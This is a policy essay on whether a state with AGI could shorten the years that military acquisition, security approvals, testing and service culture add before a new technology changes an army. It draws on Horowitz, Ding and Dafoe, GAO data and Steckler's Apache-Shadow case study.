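# Could a State with AGI Bypass Its Own Military Bureaucracy?

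## What stands between an AI model and a changed army

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all human intellectual work at or above expert level. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer who wrote about AGI for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes it more plainly as a system that could do anything a person can do today with a laptop and an internet connection. Many people in government and the AI industry expect the first state with AGI to gain a large, perhaps decisive, military lead.

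Before an AI model can change an army, somebody has to decide what the army needs, find the money, sign the contracts, connect the software to military networks, test it, rewrite the manuals and retrain the people. This has usually taken armed forces years or decades, and many defence analysts expect the same delay to slow the military effects of AGI. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI think a determined government could remove most of that delay. Who is right affects how much time rivals, legislatures and the public would have to react.

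This section assumes that AGI exists and that a state has access to it, and considers how quickly that state's forces could change, leaving aside when AGI might arrive. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise declines to say how likely AGI is and asks how it would affect war if somebody developed it. He concludes that the advantages would be real but easy to overstate, because enemies adapt and because battle destroys equipment faster than intelligence can replace it. His conclusion concerns what an army could achieve after it had changed, so it leaves open how fast the change could happen.

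### Owning a technology and fighting well with it

Adoption is the whole process by which a force comes to use an available technology routinely and well. It includes acquisition, the official process of deciding what to buy and then funding, contracting for, testing and producing it. Fielding, the delivery of working equipment or software to units, comes later. A force that has finished fielding can still be far from adoption, because its units also need doctrine, the agreed and taught account of how the force fights, and training in that doctrine. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a whole force or economy after its first use.

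The aircraft carrier shows how wide that gap can be. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) recounts that Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. The Royal Navy was also the best in the world at using battleships, and its officers at first valued the carrier for the spotter planes it could provide. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield that struck on its own, and this use transformed naval warfare. Even after this use was well known, other navies found it hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, China's navy had worked on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

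Accounts differ on who did best. Horowitz puts the Americans and the Japanese together, while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, holds that both navies had the latest equipment and that the Americans won a decisive advantage through the way they organised and operated it. The lesson survives either way. CSET quotes a memorandum by Andrew Marshall, the late director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, who wrote that technology makes a revolution in warfare possible but that the revolution happens only when new concepts of operation develop and, in many cases, new organisations. (The Pentagon is the US defence department, officially also called the Department of War since late 2025.)

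### Money and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, has turned cases like this into a general account, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. He distinguishes technological innovations, which are new devices or methods, such as the carrier, from military innovations. A military innovation is a significant change in how a force behaves and fights, meant to turn its capabilities into power, such as using the carrier as a mobile airfield. Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads and how far it shifts the balance of power depend on how much money and organisational change it takes to adopt.

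The financial barrier to adopting a military innovation depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the underlying capability is commercial or exclusively military. Commercial technologies generally spread faster, because firms have their own reasons to build them. The organisational barrier, according to Horowitz, depends on whether the innovation disrupts what he calls the critical task of the force, meaning what its members think they are there to do, and whether it threatens the standing of its elites, such as fighter pilots in an air force. The greater the disruption, the more likely it is that even a rich and powerful military will fail to adopt the innovation.

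Money and access to technology alone explain little about why one army changes before another. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe acquired railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project force rapidly, and the others later reorganised to get the same benefit.

For a state that already has AGI, the organisational requirement would be larger than the financial one for many uses. Horowitz points out that computing and hardware costs raise the barrier to entry, whereas finished algorithms are software and spread easily. Another copy of a working program costs such a state little beyond the computing power to run it. Machines that must be built in factories are an exception.

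The theory has limits as a guide to AGI. Horowitz built it to explain major military innovations and says it needs adapting to fit AI. His 2018 article covers narrow AI, or systems built for deliberately constrained tasks, and sets AGI aside because experts could not agree whether it was near or centuries off. He also concedes in a footnote that nuclear weapons, given their unique destructive power, are arguably an exception to the rule that how a technology is used matters more than the technology itself. Someone who thinks AGI is more like nuclear weapons than aircraft carriers could argue that it is an exception too.

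### Why broad technologies spread slowly

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, draws on economic history in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) to argue that it matters less which country first introduces a major innovation than which countries adopt and spread it. In the decades before the First World War, the United States overtook Britain in productivity by using machine tools in almost every branch of industry, although it did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Ding credits a wide pool of ordinary engineers, trained in land-grant schools and technical institutes, and the standardisation of basic things like screw threads. He expects AI to spread through industry just as gradually, over decades.

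His evidence in that essay concerns economies. He had made the military version of the argument earlier, with Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) class AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam, electricity and the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, finds many kinds of use, and brings its full benefits only when other technologies and practices change too. The need for those changes causes the delay. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but swapping a steam engine for an electric motor saved a factory very little energy. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

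Ding and Dafoe find a similar lag in armed forces. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. Germany gave its air force a complete set of radio equipment in 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep-learning boom of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s.

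That date deserves little weight as a forecast. It comes from a single historical case, and Ding and Dafoe say there are limits to generalising from one case. They note evidence that the wait for a productivity boost from new general-purpose technologies has shortened over time. They also concede that the autonomy of some AI systems is one of the ways in which AI differs from electricity, and much of the later dispute depends on this concession.

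The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. Although the submarine was a disruptive weapon, it spread quickly because it had a narrow use and needed only a narrow group of skilled people. Electricity spread slowly because it affected everything. By the same reasoning, a state might adopt one particular AI system in a few years but take far longer to remake its forces as a whole. A claim about "military AI" is hard to assess if it doesn't distinguish between the two.

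Horowitz and Ding agree that inventing a technology is only the first step, but they differ over how quickly rivals catch up. Horowitz suggested that commercially driven AI might spread rapidly among militaries and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe answer that buying equipment such as a dynamo is not enough, because a state needs a broad industrial base in the technology to get the full benefit. Russia's forces pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans could read marching orders that the Russians sent by radio, which helped them win the battle and capture 100,000 men.

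### The dispute over AGI

Horowitz applied his view to AGI in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He objects to two assumptions behind the idea that AGI will automatically transform war. One is that AGI will arrive at a single moment and bring a sudden jump in capability. The other is that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption, which he thinks the history of military innovation contradicts. He worries that American companies will lead the world in AI while the American government lags in using it, held back by old bureaucracy, its budgeting system and the relationship between the executive and Congress. China might adopt the same capabilities sooner even if it reaches them later.

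He does allow that a sudden jump "might be true", and if AGI amounted to having 10,000 Einsteins who never tire, he would expect many breakthroughs in fields such as materials, batteries and undersea sensing. But he denies that these breakthroughs would turn into military power on their own.

AI-risk researchers reply that every lag in the historical record involved a tool that people had to absorb. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor and train electricians, and progress was limited by how fast they could learn and organisations could settle disagreements. AGI, by definition, could do most of that intellectual work itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks how highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and says AGI will be able to do whatever they do. On this view, a new colleague is a better precedent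 for AGI than the electric motor.

Byrnes has also criticised how learning economics leads people to think about AI, in a LessWrong forum post titled *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai*. One commenter replied that the real disagreement is over whether superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, is plausible in the next decade or so. Taking AGI as given removes much of that disagreement. The remaining question is how much of the delay is intellectual work that a machine could do.

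The comparison with immigrants is weaker when the employer is an army. A firm can give a talented new hire real responsibility within weeks, but an army fills its posts by rank, security clearance and law, and it would not let a newcomer of any kind, however brilliant, certify a weapon as safe or order a strike on arrival. Byrnes's argument therefore applies much better to the work of adopting AGI than to the permissions AGI would need. Physical limits would also remain. Lavelle thinks AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, but still expects laboratories, production lines, test ranges and the networks that carry data back from the battlefield to limit its speed once intelligence is abundant.

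On the other side, Horowitz's precedents cannot settle the matter by themselves. None of them involved a technology that could draft its own manual.

### Three shortcuts and two test cases

A government that wanted to beat the historical record could use a crisis or emergency powers to suspend the laws and regulations that govern buying, testing and approval, which would remove the time spent waiting for permission. It could give the job to a new body with its own money and staff, so that the existing services have little chance to obstruct it. Or it could let AI write the requirements, contracts, software connections, test plans, security papers, manuals and courses that adoption requires, which would shorten the staff work. A government could try all three at once. Whether the time savings would add up depends on which part of the delay is longest, and on whether there is some part that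 none of them can shorten.

The answer is likely to differ between software and machines. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research group GovAI, gives an example of each in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). Steckler builds on Horowitz and Ding, and sorts the obstacles facing the American forces into eight overlapping kinds, including technical problems, culture, testing and human oversight.

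The software case is a tool for planning and targeting. The closest existing system is the Maven Smart System, in development since 2017, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. Maven relied mainly on computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, until its makers recently added large language models. An official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision raised the number of targets operators could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. Maven sped up the work of US forces in the 2026 war with Iran, where they struck more than 13,000 targets in the first thirty-eight days.

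Those figures are evidence that Maven has been fielded and heavily used. Steckler judges that this brought no strategic success and did not fundamentally change how America fights. If so, Maven is a technological innovation in Horowitz's sense but not yet a military one. An AGI version could take on much more of planning and command, and it would still need no new factories, only the data centres that run it. That makes it the easier test of the claim that a state could bypass its military bureaucracy.

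The machine case is a large force of autonomous drones, which navigate, make decisions on board and carry out complex operations without human control. No such force exists yet. Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of unmanned systems a year, but the vast majority are far from autonomous. When jamming cuts the radio link, the AI on board typically keeps the drone heading for a target its pilot has already chosen. Steckler cites a 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to roughly 70–80 percent. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone.

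Better software alone would not turn these weapons into the force that enthusiasts describe. A state would also need motors, batteries and chips in huge numbers, places to test and practise, people to launch and repair the machines, and a way to stop them from colliding with friendly aircraft or jamming each other's radios. It would need new ideas about how to fight, too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, finds that the US military might have to change important aspects of how it traditionally operates to exploit AI. The report recommends that the military draw on mass and on mission command, the practice of leaving junior commanders to decide how to carry out their orders, among other things.

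Steckler argues that senior leaders can order an army to field a new weapon but cannot order it to use the weapon effectively. That depends on hundreds of thousands of junior and middle-ranking officers and sergeants coming to believe that the weapon helps them, and he thinks persuading them could take years.

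## Where the years go: the steps of acquisition and how long each takes

An army cannot learn to use a weapon until it has one, and the United States usually takes more than ten years to deliver a major new weapon. The best figures come from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. It covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, 75 of which are major defence acquisition programmes. Of these, 43 have reached initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. They took an average of 132 months, or eleven years, from programme start. Another 17 have yet to reach that point and are expected to take an average of 149 months.

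The true wait is probably longer. The forecast leaves out six programmes so delayed that they have no new delivery date. Another eight programmes postponed tests or production decisions over the past year but kept their promised delivery dates, and GAO thinks further delays are likely. The average also excludes cancelled programmes. The Army cancelled the M-10 Booker, an armoured fighting vehicle, after more than seven years. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, the control system for GPS satellites, after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

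These averages cover the whole period from programme start to first capability. Evidence on the individual steps is patchier and comes from the budget calendar, surveys and the histories of particular programmes.

### From requirement to production

A programme begins with a requirement, a formal statement of what the force needs. Until the recent reforms, large requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), a review across all the services that was notorious for its paperwork. Much of this work comes before the official start of a programme, so the eleven years mostly exclude it. GAO also describes services that fix their requirements years ahead and hold the programme to them, and so risk receiving something expensive and already obsolete.

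The next step is the budget request, which the services begin preparing more than a year before the president sends the budget to Congress, normally in February. The money becomes available on 1 October at the earliest, so a new need can wait about two years for its first funding unless the service can move money from something else. According to Legis1, a website that covers Congress, GAO also complains that programmes must secure long-term money before military leaders fully understand what they need, and then have a reason to spend it fast to avoid losing it.

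Congress has to appropriate the money, and it often misses the October deadline. It then passes short extensions of the previous year's budget, under which new programmes generally cannot start. The 2025 government shutdown, the longest in American history, delayed funding for various defence contracts. Congress can also block changes the military wants. According to Steckler, the Air Force has pushed for over a decade to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and spend the money on one that copes better with jamming, but the appropriations committees have repeatedly refused because the replacement plans did not satisfy them.

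Contracting can take a year even when the need is urgent, as it did for the MQ-8C helicopter described below. Companies new to secret work may wait longer. The *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, draws on interviews, questionnaires and focus groups with 105 organisations in the defence industry. It puts the usual time for reviewing a company's foreign ownership, and agreeing safeguards against it, at 40 weeks or more. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which is responsible for this process, aims to finish the vetting within 14 days in 90 percent of cases, and to have any safeguards in place within a further 45 days on average.

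Programmes lose years in development when the technology isn't ready, and a quicker procedure has helped most where engineers had already solved the hard problems. The Pentagon has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, meant to produce a prototype or a fielded system within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and seven of the eight still have immature technologies. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years.

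Any system that runs on a military network also needs security approval, which can delay software for longer than all its other steps. The law requires weapons and munitions to undergo operational testing, in which ordinary users try them under realistic combat conditions. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing and evaluation account for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. The time testing takes varies enormously with the weapon.

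Production then depends on parts and factories. In summer 2025 the small firm SpektreWorks won a contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone it had copied from Iran's Shahed, and the drone flew in combat less than a year later. Bigger machines are harder to produce. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that some motor components have only two or three suppliers in the world, often none of them American. Shipbuilders also compete with AI data centre builders, who buy the same Caterpillar engines in bulk for generators.

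### A helicopter and a missile defence system

In two histories that Steckler recounts, some of these steps took much longer than others. In 2011 the US Navy received an urgent request for an unmanned helicopter that could watch the enemy and find targets. It gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, flew a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, so six of the eight years came after the first flight. Those six years were not just spent waiting for approval, since they included further development as well as operational and safety assessments. A series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of the aircraft.

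The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system, or THAAD, shoots down ballistic missiles. The Army signed the contract in 1992 and testing began in 1995. Tests failed for years, and the manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. The first system reached the field in 2008, sixteen years after the contract. It is now critical to protecting American and allied forces in the Middle East.

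An emergency order could have saved perhaps a year at the start of the MQ-8C program, and an unknown part of the six years of assessment. It might have saved very little time on THAAD, because the interceptors kept missing their targets.

### The separate delays of software

Software needs permission to run, even though it needs no production line. Under the authority-to-operate process, a senior government figure called an authorising official must accept the security risk of each system. The system's managers must first find an official who has the authority and time to take it on, then decide how sensitive their data is. They select security measures from a catalogue of more than 1,000, of which several hundred apply to most military systems. Once they have implemented and documented these, assessors check the work and the official decides. The approval covers a particular group of people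 using the software for a particular mission, so a unit with a different mission currently needs another one.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. A Defense One (2026) article sponsored by the software company Second Front gives the same range. Second Front had commissioned a survey of 200 Pentagon decision makers involved in the process, and none reported an approval in under six months. The company sells a ready-approved platform on which other firms can run their software, so it profits from the belief that the ordinary route is slow. Kane and Chaudhry cite a survey with the same result, probably the same one, so the two sources may not be independent.

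There seems to be no official data on how long the process takes. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for CSET, searched public and internal government repositories and found no baseline figures for the whole process or for its stages. She reports one cybersecurity firm's survey of its own work, in which 20 projects took up to 36 months and more than half lost time waiting for credentials or access to government portals. Twelve to 18 months is a reasonable working figure, though nobody has measured it properly.

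Carroll's explanation of the delay is more solid than any of the numbers. There are too few authorising officials, and no directory of who may approve what. At least one programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the forces, faced a backlog of more than a year. The Air Force and Space Force alone have had more than two dozen of these officials, with different forms and expectations. The officials are held responsible for security breaches but not for delay. DefenseScoop's *‘It’s about the DOD’* reported a similar complaint in 2023, from a study by Greg Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, in which a senior official said these approvals "are eating us alive".

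The engineers who work on secret systems need security clearances. According to DCSA's latest figures, reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, an initial Top Secret clearance takes 243 days for applicants from industry, and a Secret clearance takes 197. The 243 days consist of 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from PAC, the government council that oversees vetting reform, puts Top Secret investigations at an average of 57 days in early 2026, but it counts only the investigation and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. Neither figure is certain, since GAO reported in December 2025 that the official statistics contained errors and gaps, including time at the start of a case that nobody measures. People in industry told MITRE that even with a valid clearance, moving to another agency took anywhere from days to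 more than a year.

Computing sites need accreditation too. Kane and Chaudhry say this takes six to 18 months for facilities the Pentagon owns and more than two years for classified or complex systems, but they don't say who measured it. The closest evidence comes from MITRE, whose interviewees reported waits of several months to over a year for the secure rooms where contractors handle intelligence. One company submitted the same documents as another site but waited three times as long because the regional office asked for different evidence. Another company had to build a new secure room in a building that already had an approved one, reportedly because of a dispute over who controlled a door.

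The total time depends on whether the steps run one after another or at the same time. Suppose a project needs a Top Secret clearance (eight months), an accredited site (six to 18 months) and an authority to operate (12 to 18 months). The total is 26 to 44 months if each step has to wait for the one before, but 12 to 18 months if all three run at the same time, in which case a faster clearance would save no time. Planners call the longest chain of steps that must follow one another the critical path, and only shortening that chain brings the finish date forward. Even 44 months is a third of the average for a major weapon, although this comparison slightly favors software because it assumes that the program already exists.

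### Eight barriers and four causes

The eight barriers that Steckler identifies reach well beyond acquisition:

1. technical problems, meaning research that engineers must finish before the technology works at scale;
2. cultural inertia, or resistance from people throughout the forces;
3. bureaucratic processes, including the acquisition rules;
4. political obstacles, raised by legislators, companies, campaigners or voters;
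5. industrial challenges, such as a shortage of factories, workers and parts;
6. testing and evaluation requirements;
7. integration complexities, which units face when they receive a new system and have to train with it;
8. oversight constraints, the human decisions that slow down a mission.

The list shows where a project can get stuck, but judging a shortcut also requires knowing why. There are four main causes. A rule may forbid the next step until someone has completed a required action. The step may take many hours of human labour, such as writing, checking and negotiating. It may involve a physical process, like flying a prototype or casting an engine block. Or it may need the consent or trust of people who can refuse. Most delays have more than one cause, and the table lists the main ones first.

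| Step | Reported time | Who reports it | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Mostly before the official programme start | GAO gives no separate figure | Consent of the services, labour |
| Budget request and appropriation | About two years | The budget calendar | Rules, consent of Congress |
| Contract | About a year for the urgent MQ-8C | Steckler | Rules, labour |
| Development | Up to five years planned on the faster route, often longer | GAO | Physical process, labour |
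| Authority to operate | 12–18 months | Kane and Chaudhry; Defense One | Labour, rules, an official's consent |
| Top Secret clearance | 243 days | ClearanceJobs, from DCSA | Labour, rules |
| Computing site | 6–18 months, over two years if classified or complex | Kane and Chaudhry | Labour, rules |
| Operational testing | Part of six years for the MQ-8C | Steckler | Physical process, rules, trust |
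| Production | Under a year from contract to combat for LUCAS, far longer for large machines | Steckler | Physical process |

Each shortcut addresses a different cause of delay. Emergency powers and waivers remove rules, AI can take over labour, and a separate project office reduces the number of people who must approve a project, though it cannot appropriate money or make soldiers trust the result. None of them speeds up physical processes such as the cooling of an engine block. The strongest reason to doubt that the eleven-year average would hold is that AGI might shorten development a great deal by producing better designs that need fewer prototypes, although somebody would still have to build and fly the remaining ones.

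When causes of delay overlap, removing one may save little time. Even if AI took only an afternoon to write all the documents for an authority to operate, the file could still wait a year for an overworked official to review it. By law, only the government can accept the risk and issue the approval, so a contractor's AI could not sign in the official's place. Similarly, if software cut the decision stage of a Top Secret clearance from 126 days to one, the clearance would still take 118 days unless the investigation also became faster.

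Emergency powers may speed up acquisition less than some people expect, because much of the wait in industrial security seems to come from how people do the work. MITRE identified 74 problems in the way the Pentagon handles industrial security. Few came from gaps in law or basic policy. Most arose because offices interpreted the same rules differently, did things in an awkward order or ignored their own procedures. A president can suspend a law in some circumstances, but ordering offices to be consistent would have no obvious effect. MITRE studied only security, not the whole of acquisition, and relied on what companies told it, so the finding may not hold for budgets or testing.

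### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

The Trump administration has tried to shorten the process since April 2025, when the president ordered a review of acquisition rules. The Pentagon has since abolished JCIDS and replaced its programme executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, each in charge of a group of related systems. Under the old arrangement, separate offices could manage a drone and its warhead, as happened with the Switchblade during the Replicator drone programme.

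Congress made further changes in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year. The act requires the defence secretary to ensure that the acquisition system quickly delivers what the forces need and involves the people who will use the equipment. It also encourages competition and the purchase of commercial products. For software, it directs offices to presume that a security approval from elsewhere in the department is good enough. In the survey that Defense One described, 97 percent of respondents said that more sharing of approvals would save time, but 44 percent called the presumption largely aspirational and 9 percent thought it impossible.

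These reforms mostly target rules and the number of people who must agree. They do less to address the labour involved, and the Pentagon has made that problem worse in one respect. It lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, as Steckler points out, and the new portfolio executives have taken on contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that several teams used to share. He also thinks that ending JCIDS, though the process was slow, could leave companies unsure what to build. A single boss does not guarantee speed either. One office has run the F-35 fighter for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, and the programme has still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

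It is too early to say how much time the changes will save. MITRE's *2026 State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026), which measures opinion, found growing confidence and some momentum among people in the defence industry, but no consistent results across the system. GAO's averages will take years to show an effect, because most of the programmes in them began under the old rules. The record of past attempts is discouraging, and an Army history of acquisition reform from 1960 to 2009 is subtitled "An Elusive Goal". For AI, the Pentagon went further in January 2026 and set up a board that can waive non-statutory rules, meaning those the department made itself.

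### The delays that catch faults

Some of the time that acquisition takes is well spent on testing. THAAD's failed tests revealed that Lockheed had hurried, before the system was needed to defend a city. Steckler gives two examples of inadequate testing. In Vietnam, the rushed introduction of the M-16 left marines with a rifle that was highly prone to failure, and in the early 2000s the US Army issued soldiers with untested body armour. Testing doesn't catch everything, and the MQ-8C had accidents even after six years of assessment, but less testing probably wouldn't have helped.

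Testing can also save time later. Kane and Chaudhry argue that commanders work around systems they don't trust, so an AI model that nobody has properly tested may arrive quickly and then go unused. They want faster security approval for AI, but they don't want to relax the separate check on whether a model does what its maker promises. In May 2025 the Pentagon instead cut the staff of its operational testing office, by roughly half according to Kane and Chaudhry and by nearly three-quarters according to Steckler.

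The right amount of testing depends on the weapon. A new fighter jet may deserve years. Troops can try out a cheap drone at the front and throw it away if it fails, and a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit does this. An AGI that helped plan a whole campaign would cost as little to copy as the drone's software, but that wouldn't justify testing it lightly, because its mistakes could be as serious as the jet's, or worse.

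The case for keeping the security paperwork is much weaker. MITRE heard of secure rooms that waited months for approval and then passed without substantial change. Carroll says that assessors rarely understand all three of the software, the threats to it and the mission, so they produce what she calls "compliance theater". She quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while the fixes were awaiting approval.

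## Why armed services resist change: careers, doctrine and training

Even after a weapon or program passes through acquisition, the people who receive it can leave it unused. Analysts who expect AGI to change armies slowly often worry about this more than about paperwork, because a president's power to waive rules does not extend to officers' views of what their job is. A review of the field in Small Wars Journal describes four main schools of thought about why armed services change, which differ on how much an order from the top can achieve.

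### Four explanations of military change

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the MIT political scientist Barry Posen gives civilians the largest role in military change. He compares how France, Britain and Germany prepared for war in the 1920s and 1930s. He argues that armed services, if left alone, protect their budgets and independence and avoid uncertainty, so they keep doing what they know. Change comes when a foreign threat frightens political leaders into intervening, usually with the help of dissenting officers who understand the technical details. His best case is British air defence. The Royal Air Force's leaders believed that bombers would decide the next war, but in the late 1930s ministers made them give priority to fighters, which won the Battle of Britain in 1940 with the help of radar. On this theory, an order to adopt AI would work only as long as political leaders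 feared an enemy and kept pressing the services to carry it out.

Stephen Peter Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), thinks civilians matter much less. He argues that peacetime innovation comes from respected senior officers who develop a new theory of how to win. They turn the theory into tasks that people can practise, then create a path to senior rank for young officers who are good at those tasks. This helps explain why the US Navy did so well with aircraft carriers. Admiral William Moffett, who ran naval aviation from 1921 to 1933, made flying a route to high rank, and a 1926 law reserved the command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation. The process takes about a generation, because a junior officer needs that long to become an admiral.

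If Rosen is right, instructing promotion boards would matter more than ordering the services to buy AI. The US Army has started poorly by this standard. Steckler reports that officers who go through its AI scholar programme have had worse promotion results than the Army at large. The Army has also created a career path for robotics technicians, but it will not assign any of them below brigade level, so the smaller units that do most of the fighting will have none of their own.

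In *Imagining War* (1997), Elizabeth Kier instead traces military doctrine to what officers take for granted. In 1928 French politicians cut conscripts' service to one year. The army's leaders concluded that such inexperienced soldiers could only defend, and planned accordingly. Officers with other traditions might have drawn a different conclusion from the same law. The historian Douglas Porch replies in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* that France and Britain lost in 1940 because they carried out their doctrines badly, not because of the doctrines themselves. His objection concerns the French doctrine's effects, so it does less damage to Kier's account of its origins.

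Kier's theory suggests that a service would obey an order to adopt AI but interpret it to suit its own idea of war, so the same order could have different results in different services. In *The Culture of Military Organizations*, Peter Mansoor and Murray also hold that culture is more likely than official policy to determine what an organisation does. They contrast the US Marine Corps, which prides itself on deploying quickly wherever the president sends it, with the Army, which exists to win the nation's wars.

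The fourth school credits rivalry between services. In *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, Owen Cote (1996) compares two of the US Navy's submarine missiles, Polaris in the 1950s and Trident II in the 1980s. Both were better than the bombers and land-based missiles of their time, but only Polaris changed American nuclear doctrine. Cote attributes the difference to the Navy's rivalry with the Air Force, which was intense in the 1950s but had weakened by the 1980s. A government that wanted quick results from AI might therefore let the services compete for funding instead of dividing it equally among them.

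Competition also encourages exaggeration, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. One of its examples is the rail gun, which uses magnetic fields to fire projectiles at very high speed. Officials and manufacturers called it revolutionary. The Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years and cancelled it in 2021, partly because the heat wore out the barrels.

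In *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (2020), Robert Grant, an Air Force officer, tested several of these explanations on ten Air Force and Navy drone programmes. Grant found that none was sufficient alone. The services adopted drones that solved a military problem and had steady funding. Culture made adoption more or less likely but did not determine it.

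One episode in Grant's study resembles the order a government with AGI might give. In 2008 senior civilians dismissed the Air Force's leaders. The official reason was the mishandling of nuclear weapons, but Grant connects the dismissals with frustration over the wars of the time and says they changed the service's policy on drones. The fleet then expanded, mostly with simple aircraft, but the services still had not adopted the most capable types when Grant wrote. Posen's theory explains the sudden growth well, and Kier's explains why the Air Force chose the drones that least disturbed its self-image, although simple drones were also cheaper and quicker to buy.

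### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones

The US Army spent more than a decade trying to make Apache attack helicopters and Shadow drones fight together. The fullest account is *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026). Steckler served in the programme and thinks it was a serious mistake, so the article gives a participant's view, though he also interviewed other officers involved.

Teaming Apache helicopters with drones worked well at first. In 2006 the 25th Combat Aviation Brigade in Iraq paired Apaches with Task Force ODIN, a unit that flew armed and unarmed drones, to find roadside bombs and important targets. A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, says the share of missions that killed the enemy without American casualties rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. His soldiers kept modifying the drones, for instance to relay radio messages where ground towers could not reach.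 Jamie LaValley, then an Apache pilot, felt he was seeing "the future of warfare".

Ball passed his lessons on to the Army's leaders, who did not build on them. The Army returned to the idea in 2014 for a different reason. It was retiring the Kiowa Warrior scout helicopter and needed another way to scout, so it put Apaches and Shadows in the same squadrons. The Shadow was familiar and cheaper than an armed drone, and an Apache crew could watch its video and take control of it from the cockpit. An officer in the first squadron to deploy this way said the aim was to give the drone operators "a gun pilot mentality".

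Money as well as culture influenced the choice. War on the Rocks' *A Bleak Future for Army Aviation?*, an earlier defence of the pairing, lists three failed attempts to develop a new scout helicopter, including the Comanche, which cost nearly $7 billion. That record gave the army some reason to try a drone it already owned.

The Shadow drone worked poorly with Apaches. It took off slowly, could not fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely, and needed a solid runway, which soldiers sometimes had to build. It was so loud that people compared it to a flying lawnmower. Apache crews were already busy in the cockpit, and basic design oversights, such as the placement of the antennas, gave them little reason to bother with the drone. The pilots trained in Alabama, far from the drone operators in Arizona. The operators were enlisted soldiers, who were paid less than the pilots and also had to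 do the menial jobs that came with their rank. When a Shadow crashed, the unit conducted almost the same investigation as for a crewed helicopter, which discouraged experiments.

Some squadrons left their Shadows behind when they deployed to the Middle East. One company commander told Steckler that his unit had "more reliable and lethal" ways to watch the enemy. When middle-ranking officers questioned the project, their superiors blamed poor leadership or lack of effort, and lower-level commanders kept reporting progress. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion. The squadron had been the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of aerial gunnery, but only in exercises it had arranged around the drone's limits. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that the pairing would end. It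 stopped pairing the aircraft in 2025, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

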